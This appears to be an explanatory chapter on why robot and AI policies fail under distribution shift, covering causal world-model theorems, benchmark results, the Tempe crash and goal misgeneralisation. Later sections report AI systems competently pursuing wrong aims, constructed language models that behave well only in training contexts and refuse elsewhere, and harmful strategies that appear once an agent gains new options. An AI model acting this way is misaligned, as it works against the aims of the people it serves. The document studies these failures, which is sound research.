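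Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a general version of this point. They describe the environment with a causal model: a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, such as the manager switching off the devices. Unlike the training frequencies alone, the causal model gives the consequences of any intervention. An agent's regret in a setting is the expected reward of the best policy there minus that of the agent's own policy. In the building with leak detectors, driving fast has a regret of 1.2.

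The shifts in the proof are local interventions, which change one variable by a rule that ignores all the others. The rule may fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it or flip a yes to a no. The proof also uses mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a given probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred and has to choose well without retraining, as a universal policy does when it receives the correct context as an input. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients well from the start, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

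The first theorem covers an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the reward. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the reward fluctuates but not its average. The second theorem covers imperfect agents. If an agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its choices are still enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. The third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under the same interventions.

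The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the reward despite every kind of disturbance, an agent must have learned how the reward's direct causes affect it. The agent must also have learned what affects those causes, and so on back through every earlier cause.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small case with two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. When B is 0, A is 0 with 70% probability, but the observer trying to reconstruct the model does not know this figure.

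The observer asks what the agent would do under a mixture. With probability q, someone sets B to 0 and A follows in the usual way. Otherwise, someone forces A to be 1. If q is close to 1, the agent should choose 0, and if q is small, it should choose 1. The two choices are equally good when

0.7q = 1 − 0.7q,

which gives q = 5/7. An observer who sees the agent switch at 5/7 can run the calculation backwards and recover the 70%. Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 shows that A is then 0 only 10% of the time. The two figures differ, so B must influence A.

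The theorem shows that the choices of the agent in this procedure carry the same information as a causal model, even if the agent contains nothing that looks like a graph and does not use one to decide. Ordinary training may not produce an agent that makes such choices. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot generalise in this way.

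The required range of shifts is also very wide, since it includes interventions on every variable in the environment. A robot that only has to cope with different floors and loads could manage with much less causal knowledge. The framework doesn't cover shifts that introduce new variables, such as the pet in the cleaning robot's office.

A cautious policy can limit its regret without any causal knowledge if the limit is loose enough. In the corridors, a robot that always drives slowly has a regret of at most 1 in any building, because no policy can earn more than 1 there, and it doesn't need to know what the flashing light means. The theorem requires the robot to have learned what causes what only when engineers want its regret to be small everywhere, so that it is quick on dry floors and careful on wet ones.

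### When actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt proved their results for tasks in which the agent's decision affects the reward directly and does not change anything else that affects the reward. Classifying a photograph is such a task. Driving down a corridor is one only if the robot's speed has no effect on the floor, the traffic or its own later position. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) judges that this assumption restricts the results to a very limited set of tasks. Robots do most of their work by moving themselves or other things, which can change conditions that affect the reward.

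Richens and Everitt expected the theorems to extend further, since they had made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) then proved that agents able to adapt to shifts must also have learned a causal model in tasks with mediation, where a decision affects the reward through the environment. Their examples include a robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products in an industrial plant. They also show how to apply the result to sequences of decisions in a POMDP.

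The earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrates mediation with an automatic sprinkler. The sprinkler gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using water. It observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. To water correctly in a new climate, the controller has to account for the effect of rain on the grass as well as the effect of its own decision.

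In that paper, the method for reconstructing the causal model requires the observer to know in advance which variables exist, how the reward depends on them, and how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. For a robot, this would be like knowing how a motor command turns a wheel and working out the rest from the robot's behaviour. The method also requires the agent's optimal decision under every mixture of local interventions. No real robot can supply that, so for robots the result is better read as a description of what full adaptability would involve than as a test engineers could run.

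### New goals and new environments

A robot can also face a new task in a familiar place. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned to reach many different goals in one environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. They assume the agent observes the full state and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

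They prove that the agent's choices then determine a model of how the environment responds to actions. Where P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method again uses choices between two options. Suppose the robot will try a sticky door 100 times and chooses beforehand whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. It should pick whichever is more likely. If its choice changes when k is around 30, the door opens on about 30% of attempts.

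For an outcome with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.24 when n is 11 to 0.07 when n is 101, so longer goals require a more accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The bound is much less reassuring about rare events. For an outcome with a 1% probability, the same agent's error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points when n is 101, which is more than the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard for every goal of that length without having learned anything about a hazard that occurs once in a hundred attempts.

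Richens and colleagues also find that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probability of each next state, including how often two things occur together in it, even if it does not know which of the two causes the other. In the first building, the delivery robot could learn to reach any room by any deadline without finding out whether the flashing lights belonged to washers or leak detectors. It needs that knowledge only when somebody changes the devices. Good performance on a long list of tasks in one building therefore does not show that a robot will cope with another building.

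The proof covers only agents that never randomise and can fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. Randomised agents must still have learned a model, although an observer can recover it less precisely, and the proof for them requires δ to be below one half. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues had also found that their method recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

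### Planning without knowing what has changed

An agent that has a causal model may still not know which part of its environment has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) combine uncertainty about this change with uncertainty about the current state. In their example, a delivery rover learns its policy in a temperate city and then works somewhere with different friction, visibility or mechanical stress. The rover has a causal model of its original environment and a set Σ of possible shifts, each an intervention on part of that model. It maintains a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the current state is s and that shift σ has occurred. After each action, it uses the new observation to update this belief.

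In a simplified case with a single shift, suppose the rover starts with a 10% probability that the streets are icy, and that a wheel slips on 50% of icy stretches and 5% of ordinary ones. After one slip, the probability of ice is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%. After a second slip, it is about 92%. A plan that takes this into account can slow the rover down after the first slip. It can also include an action mainly to find out more, such as briefly testing the brakes on an empty street.

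There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a planner needs some structure that makes them manageable. The expected return of any fixed plan is an average weighted by the probabilities in the belief, so it changes linearly with them. The value of the best plan at each belief is the highest of these linear functions, which together form a convex surface made of flat pieces. Standard POMDP planners rely on this shape, but some kinds of uncertainty about how an environment behaves destroy it. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the shape remains when the uncertainty is about which intervention in Σ has occurred and the plan covers a limited number of steps.

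The proof lets engineers use existing planning methods, but Ghosh and colleagues note that finding the exact best policy under uncertainty about the environment is intractable in all but the simplest problems. Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments with a robot or a simulator. Observation may also fail to identify the shift. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads. Both would produce the same results. The rover can still plan well without knowing which explanation is right if both call for the same action. But if Σ does not include the true change, the rover gives that change a probability of zero from the start, and seeing more slips will never raise it.

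## Where do general robot policies fail in practice?

Vision-language-action models are the closest thing robotics has to one policy for every context, and many of them score almost perfectly on standard tests. One of the most common tests is LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm moves bowls, mugs and groceries around a table. Several policies complete over 95% of its tasks, but in conditions very similar to those they were trained in. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) keeps the benchmark's tasks but changes the conditions, including what the robot observes and how its hardware executes commands, two conditions that Wibowo and colleagues had found untested.

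The developers devised 22 changes made before a run and left in place, such as shifting a camera, and 20 made during a run, such as moving the target while the gripper approaches. The goal stays the same, and they checked that every altered task was still physically possible. They tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Under standard conditions, success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. They fell by an average of about 32 percentage points when the change came before the run, and by 26.5 points when it came during the run.

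These averages combine results that differ widely between kinds of change. The table compares three models: π0.5, which Korniak and colleagues started from; OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model; and LingBot-VA, which also learns to predict how the scene will develop. Each figure is an average over the benchmark's groups of tasks.

| Change | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
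| None | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Object has a new colour or texture | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Instruction has new wording | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Camera is slightly out of place | 0% | 15% | 6% |
| Target starts in a new position | 73% | 36% | 60% |
| Two objects swap places | 65% | 6% | 6% |
| A different object replaces the target | 51% | 50% | 43% |
| Something restricts the arm's path | 18% | 12% | 89% |
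| Timing of control changes | 1% | 0% | 87% |
| Target moves during the approach | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Object drops on the way | 66% | 17% | 1% |

### Appearance and cameras

New colours and textures did little harm, but π0.5 failed in every run when the camera was slightly out of place. Its predecessor, π0, does worse under standard conditions, completing only 64% of the tasks, but it still completed 59% with the camera shifted. Colour changes probably do less harm than camera shifts because a repainted mug stays in the same part of the image, so the policy can still reach where it learned to. When the camera shifts, the same reach lands in the wrong place.

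The choice of sensors also affects which changes a policy can handle. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a camera on the robot's wrist as well as a fixed one. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in 65% of runs with a shifted camera, against 15% for the usual version. But when an object blocked the view of the target, the version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 2% of runs, against 66% for the usual version.

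### Starting positions

A policy that has learned to pick up a bowl may fail to pick up the same bowl from another part of the table. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports policies reaching for the place where the target had usually stood in training. When two objects were swapped, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in fewer than 17% of runs. The exceptions were π0.5 and MolmoAct2, at 65% and 71%.

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) studied how much π0.5 could learn from a single demonstration. On ten of LIBERO's longer tasks, the model failed every time without further training. After imitating one human demonstration of each task, it succeeded in 33.5% of runs. They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a small extra network, which takes the action π0.5 proposes and outputs the action the robot carries out. This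 raised success to 91.2%. On a real two-armed robot, five to six hours of practice raised success on one task from 27% to 80%, though with only 15 test runs.

They then moved the objects in simulation. On three tasks, the adapted policy averaged 86% with everything in its usual place. This fell to 64% when they displaced the target objects by up to 5 centimetres, 36% at up to 10 centimetres and 14% at up to 20. On five tasks, they swapped the starting positions of two objects. The policy had succeeded between 76% and 97% of the time on these tasks, but after the swap it failed in all 750 runs.

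The version of π0.5 in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* handled most swaps, so the score of zero is not a fixed limit of the model. That version scored 93% on the unchanged tasks, so it had almost certainly been trained on many LIBERO demonstrations. The two benchmarks define their swaps differently, but the range of training examples probably explains much of the difference in results. Kowshik and colleagues found that practice with gradually larger displacements also helped. In a task with two coffee pots, it raised success with objects displaced by 10 centimetres from 23% to 75% without any new demonstrations. In a task with soup and tomato sauce, it raised success only from 14% to 29%.

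### New objects and new grasps

The same adapted policy handled some new shapes well but failed with others. With a differently shaped bowl, its success rate fell only from 99% to 91%. With a new mug it fell from 89% to 21%, and in two tasks with soup tins it fell from 99% and 83% to under 3%. Replacing a book with an object of another kind lowered it from 99% to 2%. Changes of colour and wording lowered it by only a few points.

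Kowshik and colleagues conclude that the policy copes with changes that require no new behaviour and fails when it needs a new grasp or strategy. The gripper could lift the other bowl in much the same way, but it had to make contact with the new tins differently. The walking robot Kumar and colleagues trained, which managed unfamiliar stairs, fits the same pattern.

The rule is harder to use for prediction because it isn't always clear beforehand what counts as new behaviour. Most people would say that two coffee pots require the same grasp after they swap places. The researchers say the swap changes the best order for picking them up and the direction of approach, but they gave this explanation after they knew the policy had failed. To predict failures, engineers would have to define new behaviour in advance, for instance by measuring how far the successful movements for a new object lie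 from the movements in the training data.

If the rule is right, training should include many ways of solving problems, not just many scenes. Korniak and colleagues concluded this from experiments in which high variety in the required strategies was crucial to improvement on new tasks.

An object's category is a poor predictor of whether a policy can handle it. In one group of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tasks, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* replaced the item with another that the gripper could still hold, 15 of the 17 policies failed in every run. In another group, where the robot moves a bowl to a plate, most policies still succeeded more than 60% of the time after the same kind of replacement.

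### Instructions

Rewording the instruction had little effect on most policies, but this doesn't show that they understood it, because a policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test that changes only the wording. The developers also found policies that made nearly the same movements when given meaningless tokens as the instruction, and that carried out the usual grasp when the target was no longer there.

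A robot model can have a low error on recorded actions and still fail almost every time in a different setting. *LangForce* (2026) trained one model on images and instructions and another on images alone, using two large collections of robot recordings. The image-only model matched the recorded actions almost as well, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.08 for the other model, because the scene usually showed what the robot was about to do. In simulated scenes that looked different, the image-only model's success rate was almost 0%.

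To find out whether a policy uses its instruction, a tester has to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. A policy that skilfully carries out the wrong request may have learned the wrong aim, but this test alone doesn't show that.

### Timing and physical dynamics

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, and it simulates a dropped object by moving it to another reachable place rather than letting it fall. Its scores therefore give no direct evidence of how these policies would handle a heavier pan or a greasy handle.

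The most relevant test changes the timing of control, for example by adding a fixed delay or changing how often the robot chooses new actions. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of runs, but LingBot-VA succeeded in 87% and X-VLA in 72%, so the weakness is not inevitable. Peng and colleagues had found a similar weakness on a real arm when training did not vary the delay. A policy that acts only on the current image and instruction cannot use the arm's responses to earlier commands to detect that its actions are arriving late.

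Tests on real robots include real friction and contact, but they are slow, so they include few attempts. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) took more than 20 hours to evaluate seven models, with each model attempting each version of a task once. ACT, an imitation-learning method, succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts under familiar conditions and 3 of 40 under changed ones. Its success rate was already so low under familiar conditions that the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the changes.

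### Changes during a run

A change during a task can have a very different effect from the same change made beforehand. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6% of runs when the camera was shifted from the start and in 61% when the camera moved during the run. It had the best average for changes during a run, 82%, but almost never recovered after an object dropped.

In one experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a robot arm stopped following the learned policy π0.5 after a disturbance and instead replayed actions recorded in an undisturbed run. When the camera had moved, the replay succeeded in 99% of runs, against 16% when the arm kept following π0.5, because the recording did not depend on the camera. When the target had moved, the replay never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in half of its runs. A robot that could tell the two disturbances apart would do better than either method by replaying the recorded actions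 when the camera moved and looking again when the target moved.

Pausing after a disturbance raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested, often to about the level of an undisturbed run, possibly because many disturbances ended during the pause. For the fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, pausing lowered success by 16 points.

Some combinations of changes reduced success much more than the separate changes would suggest. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of runs when the developers changed the fit between an object and the opening it had to go into, and in 92.5% when they recoloured the object. If the two changes caused failures independently, π0.5 should have succeeded in about 65% of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% with both changes. These combined scores are all close to one in eight, and there were eight tasks,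 so the policies may have still been able to do one task but failed at the other seven. Other combinations had little effect. π0.5 still succeeded in 87% of runs with a recoloured object, a new table surface and different lighting.

Extra training helped with some kinds of change much more than others. The developers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change, and then tested it on other tasks. Average success rose from 48% to 70%. Most of the gain came from obstacles, where success rose from 20% to 96%, compared with 8% to 21% for camera changes. Training on altered scenes from an earlier benchmark made almost no difference. Under changes made before the run, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with that training averaged 59.2%, and a comparable version without it averaged 59.3%.

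### Unseen homes and other successes

The best-known positive result comes from Physical Intelligence's 2025 paper on its model π0.5. Wheeled robots with two arms cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data, with tasks that included putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The company had collected data on such tasks in about 100 homes, and performance in new places improved as the number of training homes rose. This is strong evidence that a policy can work in new rooms with unfamiliar furniture and objects.

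The company tested the robot in three real homes but made most of its detailed comparisons in mock rooms. It chose the homes and tasks, and it gave credit for partial progress. Three homes are too few to estimate how often such a robot would fail elsewhere. Even if it had fully succeeded in all three, its failure rate in similar homes could be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Other successes have similar limits. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) reports that a real robot arm remained successful at picking up unfamiliar objects and placing them in containers when the containers and backgrounds were also unfamiliar, but all 80 of these trials used the same two new objects. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot recordings, succeeded in 57.4% of tasks on a benchmark of simulated kitchens, 10.8 points above the previous best.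 Its developers report that it improved most on combinations of tasks absent from training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) scored 57.5% and 59.6% on two tests of following directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings.

These figures show progress, but a robot that fails in two of every five attempts is not ready to work alone. Tasks absent from a robot's training are harder still. π0.5 averaged 24.0% on such tasks in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026). It closed a microwave and turned off a light in some runs, but failed to close a laptop and turn on an oven in others.

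### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

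This older kind of system had separate components for perception, prediction and planning rather than a single learned policy. Yet it failed to turn observations into the right context, a step that every universal policy requires. The sensors had registered her in time, but the software had no category for a person in that place, so it could not give the planner a suitable prediction.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its operators. Uber had relied on the operator to act whenever the software met something it could not handle, as happened in this crash.

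### Signs that a policy will generalise poorly

Taken together, the tests and the crash suggest several conditions that engineers can look for, most of them before a robot starts work:

- A camera's position or view differs from training, or the arm responds with a different delay. Engineers can measure both at installation.
- Objects stand outside the range of positions in the training data, even by a few centimetres, or have exchanged places.
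- An object requires a different grasp, direction of approach or order of steps, however familiar its category or colour.
- Something blocks the usual path, and the training data include few detours.
- Objects can move, fall or become hidden after the robot has begun, and the policy has not practised recovering.
- Several changes occur together that engineers have tested only one at a time.
- The policy behaves in the same way when a tester removes the target or asks for something else in the same scene.
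- People or objects can appear in places or roles that the designers' categories leave out, as in Tempe.

The last condition is the hardest to check because a test plan based on the same categories will leave out the same cases. Engineers can find some of the missing cases by recording what people do at the site before the robot arrives, including what they are not supposed to do.

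## Can a policy keep its skill and pursue the wrong aim in a new context?

Most failures in the LIBERO tests were failures of skill, such as reaching for the wrong place or missing a grasp. But a robot can also move smoothly in a new context and do the wrong thing. Suppose a kitchen robot learns to put clean mugs in a low cupboard, and the drying rack in every training kitchen holds only mugs. "Put the mugs away" and "empty the rack" then require the same movements and earn the same reward. If a new rack also holds a carving knife, a robot that has learned to empty the rack will put the knife in the low cupboard, where a child can reach it.

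A huge number of rules can fit the same training. If ten yes-or-no features describe a kitchen, there are 1,024 possible contexts. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions in each, and training settles the right action in 1,000 of them. Rules can still differ in the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, agree on everything the robot has practised. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which of these rules the robot learns depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to arrive at some rules before others.

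### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a policy keeping its skill while pursuing the wrong aim. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level and trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

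The reward was correct throughout, so a better reward could not have prevented this. Getting the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

The success rate can hide this kind of failure because an agent can get the coin without aiming for it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

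Langosco and colleagues also found two different wrong rules inside one system. Their training method uses an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

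Researchers trained an agent in a maze game to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. An agent trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys went out of its way to collect keys it did not need when it was placed in levels with twice as many keys as chests.

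### Competent failures and ordinary ones

Shah and colleagues found the same failure, goal misgeneralisation, in other settings. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included them. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's camera image upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less harm.

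Another agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples. The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. A large language model was prompted with ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before computing a sum. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

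Goal misgeneralisation can be defined without assuming that the machine wants anything. Shah and colleagues say it occurs when a system could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other task. If the system could not do the intended task even after tuning, the failure is one of skill. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path be statistically better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed set of reactions, and that its actual reward be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low", so someone has to judge how low the reward must be.

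These researchers designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### How much of training must tell the aims apart?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied why a small share of such levels might or might not be enough.

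Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended aim and the wrong one call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the wrong aim perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so its average loss is at most α. If

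α ≤ ε,

training may stop there. With both at 1%, the policy counts as good enough in training. If the two aims conflict in every level after deployment, and the policy loses 0.8 each time, its average loss rises from at most 0.01 to 0.8.

In three maze games, agents trained by ordinary domain randomisation pursued the wrong aim when too few training levels distinguished it from the intended one. Agents avoided this when such levels made up about 1% of the training levels in one game and about 10% in the other two.

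Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. A mouse that runs to the corner of a maze has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels. Training for the highest worst-case return might not choose them, because the worst case may be a level where no policy can earn much reward, as the wet floors were for the walking robot. A policy that observes which level it is in could have zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible greatest regret is zero. A policy whose greatest regret is within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best possible return in any level, including those where the aims conflict.

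The strongest version of this method worked even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the aims, but it was given the best possible score for every level. In the game with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate those scores did worse than domain randomisation. The method also assumes that the designers can generate levels that distinguish the aims and that the reward is correct in those levels. For the kitchen robot, the simulator would have to be able to put a knife on the rack and penalise the robot for putting it in the cupboard.

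### Aims left over from earlier training

Researchers have made some progress on predicting which rule an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, 100 times per pair. The agents largely had a consistent order of preference, although nothing in training had rewarded one. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices, one per object, correctly predicted which object it would choose more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs.

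Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the earlier agent had favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, so neither feature matters more in general. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. If both stages rewarded the same feature, such as a cross shape, the agent preferred that feature more strongly and learned less about the new colour.

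Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. They fitted its settings only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. Its predictions were imperfect, and the experiments used one kind of network in small mazes. Engineers also train robot models in stages, so a robot's behaviour in a new place may depend on objectives that were not part of its latest training.

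### Robots that do a different task

For robot models, the nearest equivalent of ignoring the coin is carrying out a familiar task instead of the one instructed. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests for this by keeping LIBERO's scenes but changing the instructions to other tasks that are possible in them. Models often repeated the behaviour they had learned for the scene and picked up the objects most common in training, whatever the instruction. The paper proposes comparing a model's actions with and without the instruction and amplifying the difference. Without further training, this improved π0.5's instruction-following by 9.7% and its task success by only 3.6%.

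*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) shows that a model can respond to both language and images but still choose the wrong task because it does not combine them. If an instruction nearly always goes with the same action in training, the model can learn to produce that action from the words alone. The researchers could identify the task π0.5 was carrying out from its internal state, and could redirect its choice of action by altering that state. This suggests that the model still had the skill but selected the wrong task, which makes the failure a better example of goal misgeneralisation than a missed grasp would be. As a remedy, the researchers train the model on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction requires different actions.

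### Mixtures of policies

A policy can behave well in one context and badly in another because it recognises the difference. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built language models that do this. They describe such a model as a weighted mixture of N policies,

π_w(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x),

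where x is the prompt, y is the response and the weights w add up to 1. Each component can behave differently in different contexts. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to leave the components much as they were and shift weight towards those with the highest reward in training. They proved that it does so in a simplified model where only the weights can change: every component that earns less than the best eventually loses all its weight.

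The first experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for their label, A or B. The researchers wrote responses for two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 examples, a small language model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

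After training on A, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% it had scored before the researchers changed it. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Training on B selected Bob and had the opposite effect. The pattern also held for larger models and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

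The second experiment used six labels, A to F, and 20 component policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A, D and F, and the one policy that answered all three became dominant. Accuracy on those labels rose to about 60%, but accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero because the training had also taught the model to refuse in those contexts.

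In a third experiment, the labels were years, and each component answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A company that regularly retrains a robot on last month's work could face the same problem if the robot's policy depended on the date.

### What a constructed failure can prove

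These experiments show that reward can rise in training while performance elsewhere falls to zero, even though the model can still do the task. They cannot show that ordinary training creates such mixtures of policies, because the researchers built the mixtures themselves. None of the 20 policies answered under all six labels, so training had no generally helpful policy to select. Barzdukas and colleagues call their examples artificial and do not claim that natural failures work the same way.

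Their simplified model does suggest what would happen if the mixture included a good policy. Suppose one policy behaves well in every context and starts with 30% of the weight, another behaves well only in training contexts and starts with 20%, and a third fails in training and starts with 50%. The first two earn the same reward in training, but the one with more weight gains weight faster. Solving the equations shows that when the third has fallen to 1%, the first has about 82% and the second about 17%. If the first two swap starting shares, the policy that behaves well only in training contexts ends up with about 82%, and the training reward is the same as before.

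Engineers therefore need to know what a model tends to do before its final training and what that training rewards. They could also add training contexts where the two policies earn different rewards, which is the usual reason for training more broadly.

### When the agent gains new options

In the examples so far, the surroundings or the instruction changed. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about a change in what the machine itself can do. A machine that uses a harmless strategy when it has few options may switch to a harmful one when it has many, even if its aim stays the same.

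Let U(π) be the expected score of policy π on the aim that the machine in fact pursues, and V(π) its expected value to people, where 0 is the value of not running the machine at all. At first, the machine can choose only from a narrow set of policies Π₁. Later it can choose from a wider set Π₂, because it has become more capable or someone has given it new tools. If π₁ is the policy with the highest U in Π₁, and π₂ the one with the highest U in Π₂, a context disaster of this kind occurs when

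V(π₁) > 0 and V(π₂) < 0.

Suppose training has given a cleaning robot the aim of clearing the floor as fast as possible. This works well while the robot can only put things in its bin. After an upgrade lets it open windows, it can clear the floor faster by throwing everything into the street. The rooms and the aim are the same as before. Arbital gives the example of an AI that aims to make people smile. At first it can do this only by being useful, but later it can do it by giving them heroin.

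In a small experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to cut down trees that grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, cutting faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to cut fewer. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it cut them all down.

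More options increase the danger even if harmful ones are rare, because the machine picks the option with the highest U. The table gives the chance that this option is harmful, assuming that each option has the same fixed chance of being harmful, independent of the others, and that every harmful option scores higher on U than every harmless one.

| Options available | 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
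|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

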